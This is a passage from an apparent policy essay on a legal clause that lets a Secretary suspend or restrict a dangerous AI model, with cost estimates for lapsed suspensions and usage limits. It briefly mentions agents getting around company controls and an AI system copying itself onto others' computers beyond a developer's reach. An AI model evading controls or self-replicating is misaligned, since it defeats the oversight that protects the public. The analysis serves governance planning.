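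The clause could instead let a federal judge grant one seven-day extension if the judge found, on evidence from the Secretary, that an attack or disaster had physically prevented a chamber from meeting. Judges already approve search warrants at short notice, and whether a chamber was able to meet would be a simpler question than whether an AI model was dangerous. The extension should be unavailable if the government itself had caused the obstruction.

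### Testing it against a danger that continues

The hardest case is a dangerous model whose suspension Congress fails to extend. In the earlier hypothetical example, suspending the model costs users $20 million a day, or $400 million over the 20 days its developer needs to make it safe. If the model returns sooner, there is a 10% chance that it causes $10 billion of damage.

If the suspension lapses on day 7 and the model returns to full service, the average cost is $1.14 billion: $140 million for the suspension and $1 billion for the risk. Subsection 4 reduces that loss by setting a different time limit for orders that only restrict a model's use. After the suspension ends, the Secretary can still order the company to limit the model, for example by blocking its hacking abilities, and that order can last 21 days. Suppose the limits cost users $5 million a day for 13 days and prevent 80%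 of the damage. The average cost is then $140 million for the suspension, $65 million for the limits and $200 million for the remaining risk, a total of $405 million, which is almost the same as the cost of the full suspension.

This result depends on the limits working. If they prevent only half the damage, the average cost rises to $705 million. OpenAI's agents got around controls that the company thought it had repaired, so officials should not assume that a model will stay within its limits. The milder order still gives members who doubt the Secretary's case a safer choice, because they can let the suspension lapse and some protection will remain for three weeks.

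If the danger lasts for months, the government needs another joint resolution at least every 30 days. That seems reasonable when a company still controls the model and officials can show members of Congress fresh test results before each vote. The clause would do much less against a system that had copied itself onto other people's computers, because an order to the developer would not reach those copies. Officials would need powers to search for them and disconnect machines belonging to many owners. Congress could use the time gained by the first extension to write those powers into an ordinary law, with limits and protections for the owners.
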